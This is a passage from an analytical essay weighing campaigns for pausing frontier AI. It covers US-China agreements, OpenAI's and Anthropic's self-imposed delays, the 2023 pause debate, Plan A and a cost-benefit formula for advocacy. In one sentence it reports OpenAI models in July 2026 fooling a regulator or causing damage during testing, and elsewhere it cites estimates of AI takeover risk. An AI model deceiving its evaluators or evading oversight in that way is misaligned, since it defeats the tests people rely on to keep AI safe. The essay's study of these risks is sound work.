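The content of the agreement is better evidence of what led to it than the order of events. It deals with reporting incidents, which two governments would want after a summer of them. If calls for a slowdown had driven the agreement, it would probably also address the speed of AI development, and it doesn't. Chan saw cyberattacks and runaway systems as fears the two countries share, and a hotline addresses both without requiring either side to believe that superintelligence is close.

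So advocacy probably made AI a more urgent subject at a meeting that was going to take place anyway, while the incidents did more to shape the result. Nobody can know what would have happened that September without Amodei's essay, and a less hostile essay might have led to a better agreement. But we can rule out the stronger fear that calling for a slowdown would make Beijing refuse to talk at all.

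### The companies' own restraint

The American companies could answer the Chinese charge of hypocrisy by visibly slowing down, to their own disadvantage. By the end of November they could point to two examples. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September while it improved safety and security. OpenAI said this came at a "real competitive cost". On 30 November, Amodei published his second essay and announced that Anthropic had moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

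WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei said he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. He called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security and safety work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). For 14 days after training each new frontier model, the company would not use it for research into making models more capable.

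Smaller experiments continued during the delay, so it slows Anthropic by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the effect of each measure. The results are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the first estimate is slightly too low.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
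| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later. |
| 14-day wait after every new model | AI takes over AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all office work about 4 weeks later. |
| 60- to 90-day wait required by law | AI takes over AI research about 2 months later, and nearly all office work 3.5 to 5 months later. |

The 14-day wait would do more than the more widely reported delay, as long as Anthropic keeps to it for years. Lifland thinks all of this is far from enough. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate.

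A signal of that kind has to be visible to the other side. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. Embedded evaluators could in principle confirm both. But the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies, which have trade secrets to protect, have therefore not given evaluators the full access they promised. Chinese inspectors are unlikely to get complete access if a friendly nonprofit in California can't.

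Commercial motives are also hard to rule out. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, in the largest such sale ever, and its share price rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay. But Tech Trenches reports that an index provider was adding the company to its lists that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. It also found that Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, listing it as a business risk. The delay therefore seems less likely to have been invented for the press, since a false statement in such a disclosure can have legal consequences, but the news was also not new.

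Anthropic released a new model ten days after the September essay and two more in early November. That November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had a year earlier. An official in Beijing who read the Global Times article in September would have found little reason to change his mind in the following ten weeks.

OpenAI answered Amodei's second essay within hours. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how much smarter than people AI may become, and said the limit could rise as safety methods improve. At each new level of capability, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards are needed so that more careful companies are not "at a competitive disadvantage".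 OpenAI did not explain what government's role would be, or what would happen to a developer that broke the standards.

### What came cheaply, and what never came

Trump and Xi reached a second agreement when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to a rule that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The narrower version would leave each side free to automate a great deal.

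Neither government gave up much. American policy has required human judgement over the use of force since 2012, and in November 2024 President Biden and Xi had already agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Few commanders want to hand a war to a machine anyway. The promise is almost impossible to check, because a rival cannot see whether an officer considered a decision or merely approved what the computer recommended. It may still be worth having if it makes an accidental war a little less likely. Any credit due to campaigners belongs mostly to those who have opposed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and much less to those asking for slower development of frontier AI.

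Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that week's chip policy supports his claim. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but this did not prevent the Shenzhen agreement. Amodei had asked for tighter controls, but the decision can't simply be attributed to him, because officials were dealing with a scandal over Nvidia at the time. Washington and Beijing can evidently make small promises to each other while they compete over chips, though this is weak evidence about whether China would accept a promise that required a significant sacrifice under the same conditions.

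Governments have made no promise that requires a major sacrifice. The hotline and the Shenzhen agreement do not limit training runs or self-improvement, and neither gives one country the right to inspect the other's data centres. A lack of political will is part of the reason. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and someone who believes that will see any limit as a way to lose.

The other part is technical, and better relations would not remove it. Satellites could count the missiles that SALT capped, but according to The New Indian Express, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. OpenAI wants to set its limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist has acknowledged that companies calculate it in different ways. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore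 cannot yet compare their results, and an agreement between the United States and China could not rely on the measure.

The signers of the July letter had asked for help with this problem. Joint research into verification would be a far smaller commitment than a slowdown and would not require anyone to give up a lead, so it is a more realistic next request than a speed limit. Another realistic request is the lowest level on Amodei's list, a promise not to use AI to make biological weapons. The United States and China have already renounced these weapons under a 1972 convention, so the promise would add little to their existing obligations. However, that convention has never had inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

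## How have people in AI safety weighed the costs against the benefits?

Many AI safety advocates want far more than research into verification and a promise about biological weapons. But people who fear a catastrophe have never agreed to demand a pause, and some of the best-known objections to a pause come from them.

People in AI safety held their most organised debate about these costs and benefits in September 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to find the most effective ways to do good. In *Debate series*, Ben West announced that he had asked a group of people to discuss the value of campaigning for a pause in AI development. David Manheim would explain what a pause might involve, Nora Belrose would describe its dangers and Thomas Larsen would propose a policy, with another author to follow each day.

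Scott Alexander wrote in *Pause For Thought* that all the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether it could work and whether it would help. They came closest to agreeing on what a successful pause would contain. Governments would ban models trained with more compute than GPT-4, for example, and allow smaller ones. They would also monitor chips at home and refuse to sell them to countries that did not take part.

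Alexander sorted the participants' views into five groups.

| Position | What would happen | Who argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Companies stop for six months, or somewhat longer. | Nobody in the debate |
| Surgical pause | The leader stops just before AI becomes dangerous. | An anonymous researcher at a major AI company |
| Regulatory pause | Frontier development stops until a regulator is ready to supervise it. | David Manheim and Thomas Larsen |
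| Total stop | Development stops for years or decades. | Rob Bensinger, with Holly Elmore assuming something similar |
| No pause | Development continues at its current speed. | Nora Belrose |

The empty place in the top row is odd, because many participants had signed the March 2023 open letter asking for that very policy, a six-month pause. Alexander explains that the letter was a compromise. People signed it to show support for some other position, and hardly anyone wanted a six-month pause for its own sake. Most thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big model, so the pause might have delayed nothing.

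Manheim wanted an agency like the one that approves American medicines. It would approve small models with little scrutiny and test new frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or copying themselves. Alexander argues for this on the grounds that regulators tend to fail by being too cautious. They block good things along with bad ones, which he finds acceptable if the bad thing is extinction. He claims that the United States has had no major nuclear accident since it created its Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, largely because the commission let almost nobody build a plant. This overstates the commission's record, since a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. Caution also doesn't help if a model can fool the regulator or do its damage during the test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

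Some people did not fit the scheme. Quintin Pope worried most about AI concentrating power, so he would have supported rules that helped small companies catch up and opposed rules that favoured a few large, supposedly safer ones. Elmore told Alexander that he had drawn too sharp a line between a pause and a regulatory pause. She and most other campaigners wanted a long pause in which researchers might solve alignment or governments might write effective rules. They reasoned that even if alignment turned out to be impossible, people would at least stay alive in the meantime. Matthew Barnett, who feared that a pause might never end, noted in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that the philosopher William MacAskill had suggested a far longer wait, a period of reflection lasting perhaps a million years.

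Manheim thought that many opponents of a pause objected to something its supporters had not proposed. He also concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions and very little about values. People who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and most of those who expected it to go badly seemed open to evidence that a particular system was safe. If he was right, the two sides should have moved closer together as evidence arrived.

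### The surgical pause

The surgical pause is meant to get the most safety research out of a lead in AI development. Researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, so the leader should wait until it is about to build something dangerous and then pause for almost the full length of its lead. In Alexander's example, the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind. The West pauses for slightly less than two years and still finishes first.

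Nobody knows exactly when AI will become dangerous or how long the American lead will be, and supporters of a surgical pause recommend estimating both cautiously. Most published estimates of the lead in 2026 were between four and nine months, so a pause could last no longer than that, which may be far too short. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that making a superintelligence share human values would obviously take more than three months and probably more than a year.

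A company could attempt a surgical pause without anyone's agreement. OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind had promised something similar, though Alexander found some such promises more believable than others. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* starts from a similar situation, called Plan C, in which a responsible company leads and is willing to slow down for several months. But a company acting alone can slow down only until its nearest rival, usually another American company, catches up. The most advanced developer would also have to be the most careful one, which no law can guarantee.

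Zach Stein-Perlman, another participant in the debate, pointed out to Alexander that a pause might end at the worst moment. If the United States saw China catching up, it might abandon the pause and use all its accumulated computing power in one go. Stein-Perlman was interested in keeping a lead over China because he thought a few friendly laboratories in one country would find it easier to stop racing near the end. His reasoning did not depend on China having worse values or more careless companies.

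### How have views changed since 2023?

Campaigning for a pause still had critics inside AI safety a year later. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews in which people in the field named mistakes their movement had made. Two common answers were that it had campaigned for an unhelpful pause and that it had encouraged a race by supporting the leading AI companies. There was no consensus, and the participants understood the questions somewhat differently, so the interviews can't establish how many people shared the complaint about the pause.

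In 2023, Alexander himself put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20 per cent. But he thought that without AI, humanity had a more than 50 per cent chance of dying out or seriously declining within a century. He would consider a regulatory or surgical pause that was strong if other countries joined, and otherwise mild enough to keep the United States ahead.

In July 2026 Alexander endorsed a more ambitious plan, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It is a long scenario, presented as a recommendation, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he explains the plan and calls it "our best hope to do something actually good". He is not a neutral judge, because he wrote some of *AI 2040*.

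Under Plan A, the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centres that both could inspect. The group thinks the governments could find 98.5 per cent of the existing chips. They would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they would stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use those systems, under heavy guard, to work on alignment. Unlike the treaty drafted at MIRI, this plan lets AI get much stronger before the long halt.

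Alexander still thinks a pause can last too long, because arms agreements collapse. The Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years. He cites an estimate that a country that hid 1.5 per cent of the chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage with them, so he wants the work finished in a decade or two. His position has changed less than it seems, since he already favoured a strong pause in 2023 if other countries took part. The main changes are that he now expects an uncontrolled acceleration within a few years, and that somebody has worked out in detail an agreement the two countries might sign.

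Other supporters worry most about what happens if the deal fails. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* ranks a breakdown as a bigger danger than secret projects. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if the race restarted, the two sides might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when they stopped. He therefore thinks that if the deal breaks down, any data centres built after it was made should be destroyed. But a government that has decided to race will want to keep its data centres, so each side would need a way to destroy the other's, which brings its own risk of war.

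Some readers found the plan too permissive. One of its options, Plan S, is a halt that supporters hope would last more than 25 years. Others would let research continue but restrict the supply of chips, which they think could gain 15 to 30 years. One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement put the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98 per cent if the companies continued roughly as they were, and wanted to punish researchers for sharing advances. Kokotajlo was open to stricter limits if governments would support them, but he feared that restricting what researchers could say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, did not endorse the plan but thought people should consider it seriously.

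Barnett has moved the other way, at least on current policy. In 2023 he was willing to consider a licensing system. In August 2025 he preferred no regulation for the time being, because he thought existing AI was no more dangerous than smartphones, though he expected later systems to need rules on liability. He made that comparison almost a year before the attack on Hugging Face and may no longer stand by it.

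### What do polls of the community show?

The polls are small, and none included a question on whether a campaign for a pause would do more good than harm. In *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, Denkenberger (2025) asked Effective Altruism Forum readers to place themselves on a 21-position scale from speeding up superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI, and 39 people voted.

| Preferred policy | Share | Approximate number of voters |
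|---|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% | 5 |
| Pause now in some form | 26% | 10 |
| Pause after a particular event or threshold | 21% | 8 |
| Other regulation | 31% | 12 |
| Neither regulate nor subsidise | 5% | 2 |
| Speed up AI at a safer American company | 5% | 2 |

About three-fifths of the voters wanted a pause now, a pause later or a permanent ban. But anyone could choose to vote, and a few more votes could have changed the order. The scale also treated "Pause AI now unilaterally (one country)" as one step more extreme than "Pause AI now if it is done globally", and the results combine the two. They therefore don't separate people who want a worldwide pause but think a national one would be a disaster from people who want either.

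A similar poll the same month on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, separated these positions. About 30 people voted, and they could agree or disagree with each statement. *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* reports that an immediate global pause had the strongest support, while support for a unilateral pause was near zero. The forum counts agreement minus disagreement, and the summary describes "never build AGI" as strongly opposed, so a score near zero suggests that voters were roughly divided on a unilateral pause.

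In 2023, GovAI's *New Survey* asked experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what AGI companies should do, and found broad agreement on many safety practices. This broader survey is less useful here because an expert can want every company to test its models carefully and still oppose a national pause, or a campaign for one.

### What should advocates demand?

The division over a unilateral pause had already come up in a May 2025 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *What if we just…didn’t build AGI*, Sharpe (2025) argued that humanity should not build AGI until it was far more confident of doing so safely. But he thought an immediate pause was neither feasible nor quite justified yet. He suggested that countries agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a worldwide pause.

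Elmore, a founder of PauseAI who runs its American organisation, replied that "Pause NOW" was the strongest and clearest message. She thought trying to time a pause perfectly was unrealistic, because it made agreement harder to reach. She also thought advocates who call a moratorium unrealistic help to make it so. In her view, they should ask for everything they want and not make concessions before negotiations begin.

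Carl Shulman, who had co-written *Racing to the Precipice*, answered that the full demand should be an agreement between states, which each state would carry out by regulating its own companies. He argued that if the United States slowed down alone, China would get closer, leaving American developers with less time for safety and less freedom to pause just when AI became most dangerous. He compared this to nuclear weapons, where he supports treaties that reduce arsenals but would not want NATO to destroy all its weapons while Russia and China kept theirs.

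Shulman said advocates should be wary of intermediate goals that would "make things much worse if you ultimately fail with global arrangements" but make success only slightly more likely.

Elmore and Shulman both want an international agreement, but they disagree about how governments will respond to a simple demand. Opening a negotiation with a high demand works well if the other side compromises by offering a smaller amount of the same thing. But a government that half accepts "Pause now" might stop its own companies without getting any concession from its rivals. Elmore would still count that as progress, because she thinks an American pause would slow everyone who copies American research. Shulman thinks such a pause would probably be worse than none.

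In 2023, Alexander suggested that governments could avoid this problem by negotiating a treaty and signing it only if enough others do. The objection that China will never agree is then no reason to avoid talks, unless the talks themselves create pressure to sign something one-sided. The Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, would begin a national pause before any foreign government had promised anything, so on this point it is closer to Elmore's demand than to Shulman's.

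They also disagree about timing. Shulman had said earlier that he did not sign the 2023 letter partly because he thought a pause would achieve more later, and stopping early might use up the chance. Elmore rejects the idea that society gets only one attempt, arguing that people get used to a proposal by hearing it. The 2023 letter gives her some support, since it failed to produce a pause, yet AI company employees signed their own letter about pacing three years later. Advocates can therefore ask more than once, but a pause that began, achieved little and collapsed might be much harder to repeat.

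Barnett questioned whether countries and companies face a coordination problem. He argued that an AI that destroyed the world would kill the people who built it, and that everyone would share in new medicines and higher incomes. He thought each company therefore already had good reason to choose a sensible speed, and that companies raced because they disagreed about the facts. His argument works if everyone gets the same share of the benefits. But the winner of a race would get extra profit or power, and a company that slowed down would remove only part of the danger if others kept going. The company heads who called for pacing in September 2026 behaved as though they faced a coordination problem, since each wanted the others to slow down too.

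### A break-even test

Shulman did not write his warning as a formula, but a simple one helps to organise the dispute. Advocacy pays if:

*added chance of a working agreement × its benefit > added chance of a unilateral slowdown × its harm + the campaign's own costs*

The benefit and the harm are both percentage-point changes in the risk of catastrophe. The drawbacks of a successful agreement, such as delayed medicines and the danger of tyranny, have to be subtracted from the benefit.

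Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign raises the chance of a working agreement by 2 percentage points, and that the agreement would cut the risk by 10 points. The expected benefit is 2% of 10, or 0.20 points. Suppose the campaign also raises the chance of a unilateral slowdown by 10 points, and that the slowdown would raise the risk by 1 point. The expected harm is then 0.10 points, so the campaign does more good than harm if its own costs are equivalent to less than 0.10 points. If the slowdown would instead raise the risk by 3 points, the expected harm is 0.30 points and the campaign should not go ahead. Before counting the campaign's own costs, the benefit and harm are equal when the slowdown would raise the risk by 2 points.

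The formula can also be used to compare demands. The conditional demand in the table is for a pause only if rival countries join. The numbers are again invented.

| Demand | Added chance of agreement | Added chance of unilateral slowdown | Net benefit if a slowdown adds 1 point of risk | Net benefit if it adds 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pause now" | 2 points | 10 points | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Conditional pause | 1.5 points | 2 points | 0.13 | 0.09 |

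On these numbers, the conditional demand is better even though it is less likely to produce an agreement. Elmore could reply that a complicated message would lose far more support than assumed here. She would be right to prefer "Pause now" if a slowdown added only 1 point of risk and the conditional demand raised the chance of agreement by less than 1.2 points.

A unilateral slowdown might also lead to an agreement, which would prevent most of the slowdown's harm. Eli Lifland hopes for this in proposing that the United States pause first to convince China that it is serious. The formula also leaves out other effects. A campaign could persuade officials that AI is immensely powerful but not that they should hold back, and they might then fund it for military use. A campaign could also win a modest domestic law that reduces the risk without any agreement.

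### Which numbers divide people?

People who expect little danger from AI have little to gain from an agreement. The next table applies three people's risk estimates to the same invented campaign, which adds 2 points to the chance of an agreement and 10 points to the chance of a unilateral slowdown. It also includes the invented example above for comparison.

| Estimate | How much an agreement would cut the risk | Greatest harm from a slowdown at which the campaign still pays |
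|---|---|---|
| Belrose, if an agreement removed all of a 2% risk | 2 points | 0.4 points |
| Invented example | 10 points | 2 points |
| Kokotajlo, from just over 50% to 15% | About 35 points | About 7 points |
| Greenblatt, from 75% to 7% | 68 points | 13.6 points |

Kokotajlo thinks AI is more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions, and he puts the chance of a total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even with Plan A. The two estimates cover slightly different events, so the difference between them is only a rough guide. The last row uses Greenblatt's estimates from *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), which put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent with strong international cooperation and 75 per cent with almost no effort on safety. This row overstates the gain from a typical agreement because it compares his best case with his worst.

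Greenblatt nevertheless advises people to work mainly on the cases in between, where company leaders and staff do most of the safety work. Working toward an agreement could be a poor use of someone's time if success is unlikely enough, even when an agreement would be the best outcome.

The Plan A team puts the total chance of success for its plan, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent, but the formula uses only the part that a campaign adds. If a campaign added 2 points, it would account for between a tenth and two-fifths of the total, which is a lot for one campaign. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts, with low confidence, that alarming incidents will be roughly enough to frighten governments into a deal. If so, advocates may add more by having a workable agreement ready than by making people afraid. Alexander supports Plan A partly because governments in a crisis tend to turn to whatever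 plan is available.

People also disagree about how much researchers could achieve during a slowdown. In 2023 the few alignment researchers Alexander had asked told him that GPT-4 still gave them plenty to study, while Belrose thought that research without stronger models would be poor. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the length of a slowdown matters less than how much effort goes into safety and how many resources a developer can devote to it. Kokotajlo doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers working alone, but he is more hopeful about a decade in which trustworthy AI systems do much of the work. He thinks a two-year halt to all progress would achieve little unless something else followed it.

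Denkenberger wanted to weigh any delay against the other existential dangers people would face in the meantime. Michael Dickens replied that widely available AI could increase some of those dangers, for example by making biological weapons easier to build, and that a delay would then have to achieve less to be justified.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether a unilateral slowdown does any harm. In the 2025 exchange, a commenter called Larks described three ways it might not. The other country could gain such a large lead that it had more time for safety than anyone had before. It could feel less rushed and pause too. Or it could slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Larks suggested imagining the benefits of China pausing alone, then asking how many of them would also apply if the United States did. The comparison is imperfect because a pause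 by the leader first narrows the gap, while a pause by the follower widens it.

Shulman considered the first two possibilities unlikely and partly accepted the third. But he said the gap would still shrink, and that most of the slowing would happen early, when it was less useful. Kokotajlo gives more weight to the slowing. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because American restraint would also hold back Chinese developers.

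Suppose US regulation delays American developers by six months, which delays Chinese developers by three because they have less to copy. If the Americans still build dangerous AI first, it arrives six months later, but their lead is three months shorter, so they lose up to three months that they could have spent on safety just before it arrives. If they would have used those months for safety, and each is worth more than twice as much as one of the six months gained earlier, Shulman is right to oppose the slowdown. If they would have kept racing, the shorter lead takes away little safety work, and Kokotajlo's plan to regulate at home first looks much better.
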